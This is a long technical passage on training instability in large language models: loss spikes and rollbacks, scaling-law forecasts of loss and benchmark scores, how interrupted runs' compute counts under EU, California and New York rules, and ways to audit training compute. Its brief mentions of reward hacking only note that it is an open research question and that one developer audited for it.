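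The barrier disappeared if the copies separated a little later:

| Network | Images | Barrier vanishes after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | 20% |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies that separate later end up closer only because they have less time to drift apart. They gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the results were indistinguishable from those without the extra training.

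If large language models behave in the same way, a late rollback would lead to a model in the same region as the discarded branch, but an early one might not. The K2-Horizon flagship returned to step 82,001 after its wide spike, about 18% of the way through pretraining. That is close to where ResNet-50 settled, so the comparison is inconclusive for this rollback. Many spikes happen even earlier. *K2-V2* reports that the great majority of its spikes, including those on discarded branches, fell in the first 40% of pretraining, and especially in the first 20%.

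The K2 Team's methods suggest that its models eventually settle. The team started the flagship's next training stage from the average of four checkpoints, spaced 1,500 steps apart at the end of pretraining, and the averaged model worked. This is weaker evidence than a test with separate branches, because the checkpoints came from a single training path. After the later stages, however, the team trained five specialist models from one checkpoint and merged their weights, and *K2-Horizon* reports that the merged model kept most of each specialist's gains. Both cases concern the end of training, when branches have had little time to diverge.

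Two networks with a low barrier between them could still give different answers to many individual questions. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models which cannot be connected in this way must rely on different mechanisms, but it does not follow that connected models rely on the same ones. Frankle and colleagues also studied only image classifiers, the largest of which are tiny compared with current language models.

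### Choosing one branch over another

A rollback adds randomness and also makes the final model a product of selection, because engineers discard a branch when they see a particular behavior and keep another in which they did not see it. The K2-Horizon monitor, for example, judged branches by training loss alone.

Selection on loss can affect a trait that nobody measures, but only if the trait is linked to spiking. Suppose half of the possible continuations from a checkpoint would give the model some unwanted habit. If continuations with and without the habit spike equally often, the surviving branch still has a 50% chance of having it. If those with the habit spike 80% of the time and the others 40%, then 20% of the first group and 60% of the second survive, so the habit's share among the survivors falls to 25%. If the spiking rates were reversed, it would rise to 75%.

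Nobody has measured whether spikes or restarts are linked to what a model learns in a large run. There is some reason to expect a link between spikes and general ability, since the two PolyPythias runs with spikes also ended with abnormal accuracy, so a developer who discarded runs with spikes would have discarded these two abnormal models. There is no comparable evidence for or against a link to refusal or honesty.

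### Scores that fall while the loss stays normal

Selection on loss also misses changes that don't appear in the loss. The clearest public example is the 28-point drop on MMLU-Pro in K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, which happened without a loss spike. The drop came 20,000 steps into the first stage after pretraining, a 55,000-step stage that introduced longer documents and more instruction data. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by about 15 points at the same checkpoint. At the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop.

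The flagship had milder episodes of the same kind. During the last stage of the same phase, its scores on MBPP, a programming test, and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell sharply and recovered by the next checkpoint. The training loss did not change noticeably.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The 3.7B model's loss is an average over about 20 million tokens per step. If the model became much worse at one token in a thousand, with the loss on those tokens rising by 1 nat, the average would rise by only 0.001 nats. The flagship's loss ordinarily fluctuated by about 0.012 nats from step to step, which would hide a rise of that size. But a benchmark score can depend entirely on a few such tokens, such as the letter that states the final answer.

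The K2 Team does not explain the drops. The model may have briefly lost some ability, or it may have changed how it presented its answers so that the scoring program marked them wrong. The fast recovery fits the second explanation somewhat better, because a format is easier to relearn than knowledge. Comparing the model's written answers at that checkpoint with those at neighboring checkpoints would help settle this, and the team has released checkpoints from every stage.

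If the final stage had ended during such a dip, the team could have released a much weaker model with a normal loss curve. Regular benchmark tests guard against this, but only for the abilities and checkpoints they cover, so they would not show a dip that began and ended between two tests.

### Refusal, honesty and reward hacking

No published study appears to have tested whether refusal, honesty or reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is computed) varies between pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed, or between a spiked branch and the branch that replaced it. Closed laboratories may have made such comparisons privately.

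The nearest evidence comes from a study of gender bias, in which van der Wal and colleagues tested how often their models preferred male words or stereotypical sentences. The preference for male words appeared suddenly between steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn grammatical gender. The bias scores also varied widely between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to the tests, which are small and contain some poor questions, rather than to real differences in bias. A study of honesty would face the same problem and would have to test each model several times to learn how much of the variation between models is measurement noise.

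*K2-Horizon* includes a safety evaluation and an audit for reward hacking, but the K2 Team trained each model only once, so the results cannot show how much safety or reward hacking would change with another seed.

The K2-65B checkpoints would allow a first test. Developers mostly teach refusal after pretraining, and pretrained models seldom refuse requests consistently, so the checkpoints would need safety tuning first. LLM360 also released its fine-tuning code and safety-tuning data. A researcher could use these to tune a spiked checkpoint and its normal counterpart the same way, with several seeds for each, and compare how often the resulting models refuse harmful requests. If the rates differed by more than they vary between seeds, the spike, or the split between the two branches, would have changed how the model responds to safety training.

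Such a test would measure the effect of severe damage, which developers already try to remove by rolling back. To learn whether two healthy branches differ in these traits, researchers would need checkpoints from both, but developers rarely have a reason to keep a healthy branch they do not intend to use.

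## Forecasting the loss and capabilities of a run that may fail

Developers usually train their largest models only once, so they predict what a recipe will produce by training many small models and extrapolating. These forecasts of the final loss can be very accurate, but they assume that the run finishes with the recipe it started with.

### Fitting a scaling law

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* defines a scaling law as a function that predicts the loss of an expensive model from cheaper ones. The usual formula comes from the 2022 DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla rule:

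$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. The other terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training text.

Developers measure compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A forecast takes four steps:

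1. Fix a recipe that sets every hyperparameter from the model's size and token budget.
2. Train small models at several compute budgets, dividing each budget between size and data in different ways.
3. Find the division that gives the lowest loss at each budget.
4. Fit a curve through those lowest losses and extend it to the planned budget.

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats the division between size and data as the main use of such laws. Compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$. If every model uses the best division, the formula depends on compute $C$ alone:

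$$L(C)=E+K\,C^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Chinchilla's exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give a $\gamma$ of about 0.15. Suppose the largest small run reached a loss of 2.30, of which 1.70 is the floor, and the planned run will use 300 times as much compute. The remaining 0.60 shrinks by a factor of $300^{0.15}$, or 2.35, to 0.255, so the forecast loss is 1.955. If the true exponent were 0.14, the final loss would be 1.970, about 0.8% higher. A forecast accurate to 0.2% would require knowing the exponent to within about 0.003, even if the floor were known exactly.

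Small errors in loss also correspond to large differences in compute, because the curve is so flat. In this example, a run that finishes 1% above its forecast loss has only matched what the recipe should have reached with about 40% less compute. A 0.2% miss is equivalent to about 10% less.

The largest of the small runs strongly influences the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a page on a later stage of training for one family of small models, lets readers remove runs from the fit and see the effect. Removing the largest small run makes predictions for larger runs worse, and the fit breaks down as more runs are removed.

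### Scaling the hyperparameters together

A fit to small models is useful only if the large model is tuned as well as they are. The best settings change with scale, so the training recipe needs a rule for adjusting them.

The K2 Team's rule for the learning rate $\eta$ was to lower it with the square root of the number of active parameters. The team set weight decay through a timescale

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

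where $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient and $T$ the number of steps. The timescale is roughly the fraction of the run over which weight decay shrinks old values away. It was about 4% for the 3.7B model and 10% for the 32B model. *K2-Horizon* reports that $\tau$ followed the inverse square root of the number of training tokens per parameter in the four models with the same token budget. These two rules fit together neatly. With equal tokens and steps, a larger model has a lower learning rate and fewer tokens per parameter, and a single coefficient of 0.06 satisfied both rules for all four.

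Marin's rule for its latest model, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, also includes the batch size. Dial (2026), who led the model's design, gives it in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*:

$$\eta_{\text{Adam}}=0.0876\;D^{-0.346}\,d^{-0.345}\,\sqrt{B}$$

where $d$ is the model's width and $B$ the number of tokens per batch. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and a batch of 46.1 million tokens, the rate is about 0.00076. The parameters that use a variant of Muon get 13/3 of that, or 0.0033. Doubling the token budget alone lowers the rate by 21%. Doubling the batch as well, so that the number of steps stays the same, raises it by 11%.

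A poor choice of one setting can change the loss by more than the error in a good forecast. When the K2 Team halved the batch size in small 61-layer models and retuned the learning rate, training loss fell by 2.7% to 5.1%. Validation loss changed much less, from 1.1% better to 0.1% worse, so the conclusion also depends on which loss the researchers fit.

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that most scaling laws are fitted to models with a narrow range of fixed hyperparameters. They trained transformers of many shapes with up to 2 billion parameters, and the fitted law's recommendations changed with the shapes and settings they included. A scaling law is therefore specific to the models and training settings used to fit it.

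### Forecasts published before the run

Marin has tested its forecasts by publishing them before training ends, so no one can adjust the fit to match the result. Its Delphi suite of open models ranges from $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs of training compute. Will Held and other Marin contributors describe the fit in a 2026 post, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.

The small models include both good and poor splits of compute between parameters and training tokens. One of them, described in Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, trained on about one token per parameter. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter.

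Delphi's recipe multiplies the learning rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is now the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. This factor is 0.19 for the largest model. The optimizer keeps the norm of each weight matrix at its starting value, so the recipe doesn't need weight decay.

Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using runs with about 1/300 of the compute. Marin also trained several copies of the models at $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs with different seeds, so outsiders can check how much of an error of this size could be due to chance.

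Marin's next test was a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and a budget of $10^{23}$ FLOPs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the preregistered loss as 2.252. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the result "landed within 1%" of that figure, or between about 2.23 and 2.27. Liang and Hall are Marin's two founders. A mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, trained on ten times as many tokens, also finished within 1% of its target. Dial reports no loss spikes in either run.

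These are good results, though 1% is a looser standard than it sounds because the curve is so flat. Hall writes that the team knows "almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before a launch, which is more confident than the number alone would justify.

### Matching loss curves in K2-Horizon

The K2 Team compared the loss curves of the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models, which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. For each model, the team divided the loss at every step by the median loss over the last 1% of steps and plotted the result against progress after warmup. The four curves nearly coincide, although the models' active parameter counts differ by up to a factor of nine and one model is a mixture of experts.

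The division makes every curve end near 1, so agreement there is uninformative. If one model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and another's from 2.4 to 1.2, both normalized curves run from 2 to 1, although the second model's final loss is 20% higher. The comparison tests whether the curves follow the same path to the endpoint, because the division does not force their earlier parts to agree.

If loss follows a common path across model sizes, engineers could use that path to forecast a run's final loss from its loss partway through. For example, if smaller models' loss at the halfway point was 1.05 times its final value, a larger model with a loss of 1.00 at that point should finish near 0.95. This forecast would correct for a wrong guess about the starting level, but it can't be made before the run begins.

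The plot also omits most of the instability because it covers only the accepted trajectory and shows every 100th step. A spike that lasts four steps has a 4% chance of appearing. The 7B model had 43 rollbacks, the deepest of which discarded 22,124 steps, and the 3.7B model had one, but a reader could not distinguish the two runs by their normalized curves.

The curves are encouraging evidence that a run can return to its expected path after many rollbacks, as the 7B model did. They also show that a smooth scaling relationship does not predict how many rollbacks a particular model will need, even when the models share a training recipe.

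### What a forecast leaves out

The scaling formula has no term for divergence and gives a finite loss for any model size and number of tokens. Researchers fit it to small runs that finished, which contain no information about instability that appears only above a certain size.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model is the clearest example of a recipe losing its stability at a larger scale. Marin deliberately reused the data mixture and AdamW schedule that had behaved well at 8 billion parameters. Most of the recipe transferred, but training became unstable. Sensitivity to the learning rate also rises with model size, and deeper models tolerate less noise in their data, so a stable small run is weak evidence that a much larger one will be stable.

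Developers can look for such failures separately by testing under harsher conditions than they plan to use. Before launching the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial's team tried its optimizer on the token embeddings of a small mixture-of-experts model trained with only $9\times10^{18}$ FLOPs. At the planned embedding learning rate, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times that rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times that rate it was about 700 times. Although the planned setting had looked fine by itself, the team moved the embeddings to ordinary Adam.

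The team also found that, without z-loss, the loss blew up when small models were trained far past the usual number of tokens. Their optimizer kept the size of the output matrix fixed, but the gain on the hidden state entering that matrix kept growing, so the output scores grew too.

The software also had an error in how it computed the size of the output matrix across several GPUs. In about one run in ten, this error made the matrix's norm collapse about once every 10,000 steps. A pilot of 1,000 steps would have had roughly a 1% chance of revealing it. The full run took about 390,000 steps, so an affected run would have hit the error about 39 times.

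Even a stable run can deviate from its forecast if engineers change the recipe. *Trinity Large* reports that Arcee increased the batch size by a third partway through training, and was comfortable doing so partly because Muon works well with large batches. Marin's formula would call for a 15% higher learning rate after such a change, so a forecast made for the original recipe would no longer strictly apply. Changing the data mixture has a larger effect because it shifts the level of the loss, as it did at the start of the K2-Horizon flagship's second phase.

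*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs the project's engineers, describes a public forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, a collection of evaluation texts. The team based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. The team then updated the data mixture, changed it again for a second phase, and lengthened the training sequences twice.

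Those changes probably improved the model, but they weaken the test of the forecast. If the final model beats the forecast, the gain could come from the new data or from an error in the fit, and one run isn't enough to tell which. A fixed test set such as Paloma at least keeps the measurement constant, whereas the training loss changes whenever the data does.

### The cost of trying again

The simplest way to add failure to a forecast is to count attempts. Suppose each attempt fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the developer starts again after every failure. The expected number of attempts $n$ satisfies

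$$n=1+p\,n,\qquad n=\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.15$, the expected number of attempts is about 1.18, and the chance of two failures in a row is about 2%. Developers who budget for one run would therefore need about 18% more attempts than planned on average, though most would need no extra attempts and a few would need several.

The estimate of $p$ is usually poor. The 35-layer model in the noise experiments diverged in 15% of runs, but its true divergence rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so the expected number of attempts is between 1.03 and 1.61.

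Failures also rarely use a full run's compute. If a failed attempt has used a fraction $f$ of a full run on average, the expected compute, in units of one full run, is

$$1+\frac{f\,p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.15$ and failures halfway through, this is 1.09. A rollback to a recent healthy checkpoint makes $f$ much smaller.

The assumption that runs fail independently matters more than the exact failure rate. A 15% failure probability can mean that each run has a 15% chance of failing through bad luck, or that the developer is 15% sure the recipe is flawed and will fail every time. The calculation above applies to the first case. If the recipe is flawed, another attempt with a new seed also fails, and the expected number of attempts is infinite. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run looked more like a flawed recipe, since its spikes kept returning until the team changed the model.

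When a run has a deadline, even a small chance of failure is a serious risk. Marin had 768 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips from mid-July and wanted a model by December. Dial divided the time into about 25 days of preparation, 80 of training and 15 of buffer. A complete restart after the fifteenth day of training would have used up the buffer. In its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin went back a sixth of the run to repair the data order. Repeating the same fraction of the new run would have taken about 13 days, which would barely have fit in the buffer.

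Dial therefore gave great weight to the two earlier runs that had no spikes. A design very different from theirs would have lacked this evidence of stability, so it would have needed a larger advantage to compensate. Pretraining finished on November 5, ahead of the announced date of December 1.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, and capabilities don't improve evenly as loss falls. Suppose a model must write 20 tokens correctly to answer a question, with the same chance of success on each. At 90% per token it answers 12% of questions, at 95% it answers 36%, and at 99% it answers 82%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability.

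Scores can also stay flat while a model improves. On a question with four options, a model may raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 24% but still answer wrong if it gives another option 40%. In the Delphi models, accuracy stayed near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, even when the underlying probabilities were improving smoothly.

Marin handles this with a forecast in two steps. It uses the scaling law to predict a smooth measure, such as the log-probability of each answer choice or, for tasks where the model writes text, the number of bits needed per byte of the reference answer. It then converts that measure into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which it fits to other developers' models. With $s$ as the smooth measure, such a curve has the form

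$$\text{accuracy}=c+\frac{a-c}{1+e^{-k(s-s_0)}}$$

where $c$ is the score from guessing, $a$ the highest score, $s_0$ the midpoint and $k$ the steepness. Marin applied the method to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, HumanEval, a programming test, and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K.

An error in the predicted $s$ changes the accuracy forecast most near the midpoint of the curve. With $c=0.25$, $a=0.95$ and $k=10$, an error of 0.02 in $s$ shifts the accuracy forecast by about 3.5 points at the midpoint but only about 0.1 points when $s$ is 0.5 below it. A precise loss forecast is therefore least useful for predicting scores on tests that the model is just learning to pass, which are often the ones of most interest.

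The conversion also assumes that loss and benchmark scores are related in the new model as they were in the older ones. A developer who adds many worked math problems to the training data can raise accuracy on math tests without changing the average loss much. Models trained on the same data can also score differently at similar loss. The K2 Team found that the loss of its 36B-A4B model closely tracked that of its 32B model, but at the end of pretraining the 36B-A4B model trailed by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks. The loss predicted the scores roughly, but a gap of that size can change the ranking of models that are close together.

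The K2 Team chose the flagship's data mixture by comparing the benchmark scores it predicted for each mixture at production scale instead of the scores from small experiments, which led it to use more web text. Using predicted scores was sensible if small models scored near chance on the benchmarks, but it makes the choice of mixture depend on the accuracy of the extrapolation.

The choice of which checkpoint to test adds a separate error. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of the model's success rate on similar problems. Brief drops like the 28-point fall in the 3.7B model's MMLU-Pro score are much larger than that, and they can occur without a loss spike. A forecaster who compared the prediction with a single checkpoint from such a drop would conclude that the method had failed. Averaging scores over several neighboring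 checkpoints reduces this risk and takes little extra compute.

### A delay or a surprise

One view is that instability threatens the budget and schedule but hardly affects what the finished model can do. K2-Horizon's curves support this view, because models with very different numbers of rollbacks followed the same normalized path. Engineers also discard the damaged branch and keep trying until the run resembles the one they planned, which is the run the forecast describes. If this view is right, a developer with a tested recipe could treat the forecast as a good guide to the model and add weeks to the model's expected date.

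The opposing view is that the forecasts look reliable because runs that go wrong tend to drop out of the comparison. Marin's successes with mixture-of-experts models came from runs with no spikes. If a run needed a new architecture halfway through, a forecast for the original recipe can't be checked, because that recipe never produced a final model. The K2 Team also did not publish a forecast of the final losses in advance.

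Both views can be right about different runs. Rollbacks that leave the recipe unchanged probably reduce a forecast's accuracy only slightly, so the first view fits them well. After a repair that changes the model, optimizer or data, the developer is training something other than what was forecast. Such repairs are most likely when a developer moves to a new scale or design. Marin's history includes both cases. Its 32-billion-parameter run needed a repair, and its later runs benefited from what the team learned.

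Forecasting is harder for outside observers, because closed laboratories seldom publish their recipes or the small runs behind them. Observers mostly extend trends across released models, and these trends can break even without any instability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluator METR, examines a rare disclosure by OpenAI. The company published the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase.

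The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the older trend for a year would have missed most of the improvement. The test text is code, so more code in the training data could explain part of the change without an equal gain in other abilities. Marin saw the same effect on a smaller scale when a mixture with more code lowered the training loss of its 67-billion-parameter model. For forecasters outside the laboratories, unannounced recipe changes probably cause more error than loss spikes do.

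## Counting and checking the compute of an interrupted run

Outside forecasters often start from an estimate of how much compute a developer used, and some laws impose duties on developers whose models pass a compute threshold. For a run with rollbacks, the compute total depends on whether it includes the steps the developer discarded.

### Three totals for one model

The phrase "the compute used to train a model" can refer to any of these amounts:

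- **Accepted compute** covers only the steps on the accepted trajectory, which produced the final weights.
- **Run compute** also covers the erased branches, including steps that the cluster repeated after a restart.
- **Development compute** adds everything else the developer spent on the way to the model, such as pilot runs, tests of new recipes and models it never released.

Accepted compute and run compute differ by the steps that the run rewound. If a run ends at step $N$ and its resumes moved it back by $r_1, r_2, \dots$ steps, the cluster executed

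$$E=N+\sum_i r_i$$

steps. A run that reaches step 1,000, returns to step 750 and then finishes at step 2,000 has executed 2,250 steps.

Accepted compute is the best guide to what a model can do, because discarded steps did not contribute to its final weights. Run compute is closer to the total you would find in the cluster's records. Development compute is roughly what another company would need to reach the same result without learning from anyone else.

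For Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, run compute was well above accepted compute. Marin counts 6.437 trillion tokens in the final model: 2.679 trillion before the switch to query-key normalization, 2.684 trillion after it and 1.074 trillion in the last stage. Marin ran the last stage twice because leaked test questions and poor shuffling had spoiled the first attempt, which also used 1.074 trillion tokens. The failed repairs at step 80,000 used about 0.02 trillion more. The discarded tokens equal 17% of those in the final model, and nearly all of them were discarded because of faults in the data, not instability.

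The figure for the failed repairs is probably too low. Marin's retrospective puts them at about 2,000 steps (0.067 trillion tokens at 33.6 million tokens per step), but elsewhere describes them as runs of a few thousand steps. If the run with the rebuilt optimizer state and the run with Muon each lasted 4,000 steps, the discarded share would be about 21%. Marin also calculated its totals from step counts, so they leave out steps repeated after hardware interruptions. There may have been many interruptions, because the run began on spare chips that the cloud provider could take back at any time.

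The public figures for K2-Horizon give only loose bounds on the number of steps discarded in rollbacks. *K2-Horizon* lists the number of rollbacks in each run and the depth of the deepest one. Each rollback discarded more than 250 steps, because the K2 Team counts shorter rewinds as restarts, and none discarded more than the deepest. The table gives the bounds as percentages of each run's accepted steps.

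| Run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 3 | 6,005 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 3.7B | 1 | 453 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 7B | 43 | 22,124 | 3.0% | 86% |
| 32B | 13 | 2,747 | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 36B-A4B | 5 | 2,072 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 29 | 4,217 | 5.3% | 58% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 11 | 3,761 | 2.6% | 17% |

Phase 1 of the flagship's run had 29 rollbacks of at most 4,217 steps each, so they discarded at most 122,293 steps, or 58% of the 210,000 accepted steps. The true share is probably far lower, since most rollbacks must have been shallower than the deepest. This bound leaves out restarts, though. The run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500, and forty restarts of 250 steps each would add another 5%. The K2 Team released its training logs, so anyone could get an exact count by adding up the rewinds.

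Development compute is much larger than either of the other totals, according to the few estimates available. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The final-run share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

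Denain and Wu converted each released model's FLOPs into dollars:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOPs per second}\times\text{utilization}\times 3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. The cost estimate here assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The K2-Horizon flagship's accepted pretraining took about $2.1\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, which would have cost around $5.4 million at the midpoints of both ranges.

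The method starts from the compute of the released model, so erased branches mostly end up in the share that Denain and Wu assign to other research. Even if OpenAI's final runs had discarded 17% as much compute as they kept, counting it would raise their share of the budget only from 9.6% to 11.2%. The percentages measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOPs than of the dollars. The 2024 split may also be out of date, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

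### What the laws count

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give the most detailed counting rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs of cumulative compute is presumed to match the most advanced models in capability. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and manage the model's systemic risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

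Under the guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates and compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the provider rejects. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute used for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten.

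Providers may leave out the compute used for evaluations, for training a parent model used in distillation, and for recomputing activations to save memory. They may also leave out experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them.

The guidelines don't mention erased branches, and providers could reasonably read them as either counting or excluding that compute. The argument for excluding it is that the updates on an erased branch changed weights that no longer exist, so they are not updates "in the model", and the engineers kept only what they learned. This argument fits Marin's abandoned last stage well. The rule on rejected samples supports counting the compute, because a developer who trains several branches from one checkpoint and keeps the one with the lowest loss is selecting, much like a provider who picks ten samples from 100.

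The case for counting a branch's compute is stronger when the developer ran the branch to choose among alternatives than when a spike forced a rollback.

The estimation method can determine whether the erased branches are counted, without anyone noticing. Providers may multiply the number of chips by their time in use, peak speed and utilization. That total includes the erased branches unless the provider subtracts them. They may instead use a formula for large dense models, $6\times P\times D$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. This estimate leaves out the erased branches if the provider takes $D$ from the final step count.

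Either estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30%, and Marin's 17% would fall within that margin. The formula gives about $1.2\times10^{24}$ FLOPs for Marin's model, or $1.4\times10^{24}$ with the discarded tokens, both far below the $10^{25}$ threshold. The rule would matter for a run with $8\times10^{24}$ accepted FLOPs, which would pass the threshold if the erased branches added 30%.

Providers are supposed to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should monitor actual and expected use throughout training. An unstable run could therefore cross the threshold midway and bring the provider under the law, if compute spent on erased branches counts.

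California and New York use a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. California's SB 53 (2025), reproduced in full in the AGORA archive of AI laws, counts computing "for the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has nearly identical wording. The amendment became law in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

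| Rule | Erased branches | Failed runs | Training that starts from existing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but experiments that only taught people something are exempt | The compute behind those weights counts |
| California SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the count, but starting a large enough run makes a company a "frontier developer" | The original run and later modifications count |
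| New York RAISE Act | Not mentioned | Same as California | Same as California |

The phrase "computing for the original training run" fits run compute somewhat better than accepted compute, but neither legislature addressed the point. Both laws cover developers who have "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intend to use enough compute. A company that plans a run of $2\times10^{26}$ operations and abandons it a tenth of the way through would still be a frontier developer.

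The rules on existing weights affect repairs like Marin's, which added query-key normalization by starting a new architecture from the old model's weights at step 80,000. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train those weights on 2.679 trillion tokens counts toward the new model. Without such a rule, a developer could reset the count to zero by changing the architecture.

New York's original law also had a spending test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm analysis, says the law covered models whose compute cost more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from frontier models. The amendment removed both provisions. A spending test might have been easier to check against invoices, which include charges for erased branches of a run.

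The thresholds may change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure of $10^{25}$, but that it had not committed to doing so. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

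### Chip-hours and step logs

Outsiders could currently verify very little about a run's compute. California and New York require transparency reports, but these do not have to include a compute total. In the EU, a provider's notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and the provider should document its assumptions, but the figures come from its own records.

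An auditor with access to those records could start with chip-hours. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, ran for 60 days. At full speed they would have performed $5.1\times10^{25}$ FLOPs. At 15% utilization the total is $7.7\times10^{24}$, and at 35% it is $1.8\times10^{25}$, so the same chip-hours could put a model on either side of the EU threshold. Chip-hours give an upper bound on the compute, but they don't show how much of it went to erased branches and how much to accepted steps.

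Step logs narrow the range. Suppose a developer declares 210,000 accepted steps of 10 seconds each, 20,000 rewound steps and 200 restarts of about six and a half minutes. These take 24.3, 2.3 and 0.9 days, or 27.5 in total. If the cluster was busy for 35 days, 7.5 days remain unexplained. This check needs no access to the model, but it depends on logs that the developer could have altered.

### Replaying sampled segments

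Replay tests whether the logged training happened. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves checkpoints along with the data and settings used between them. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved version.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a system for enforcing rules on large training runs around this idea. It has three parts:

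1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
2. The developer keeps enough information about every run to show how it produced the weights in those snapshots.
3. Governments track the supply of AI chips, so that nobody can gather a large unregistered stock.

Snapshots don't have to reveal the weights. A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, is enough to show later that a checkpoint is the one the chip held, because any change to the file changes its hash.

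An auditor would need to replay only a small sample. If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and the auditor replays $s$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$1-(1-f)^s$$

If 5% of segments are false, replaying 60 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The K2-Horizon flagship's checkpoints, saved every 250 steps, divide its pretraining into 1,800 segments, so 60 replays would repeat 3.3% of the run.

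Storing the checkpoints is difficult. Each holds 379 billion weights and two optimizer averages per weight, or about 4.5 terabytes in FP32, so 1,800 would take up 8.2 petabytes. The K2 Team usually kept only one checkpoint per 5,000 steps, which leaves 90 long segments. Replaying 60 of them would repeat two-thirds of the run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a test that uses less compute because it needs no retraining. A model temporarily overfits to text it has just seen, so the auditor can check whether the loss on the declared data fell more between two checkpoints than the loss on other text. The developer commits to a random seed in advance so that it can't choose a convenient data order afterward. Their procedures caught a wide range of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

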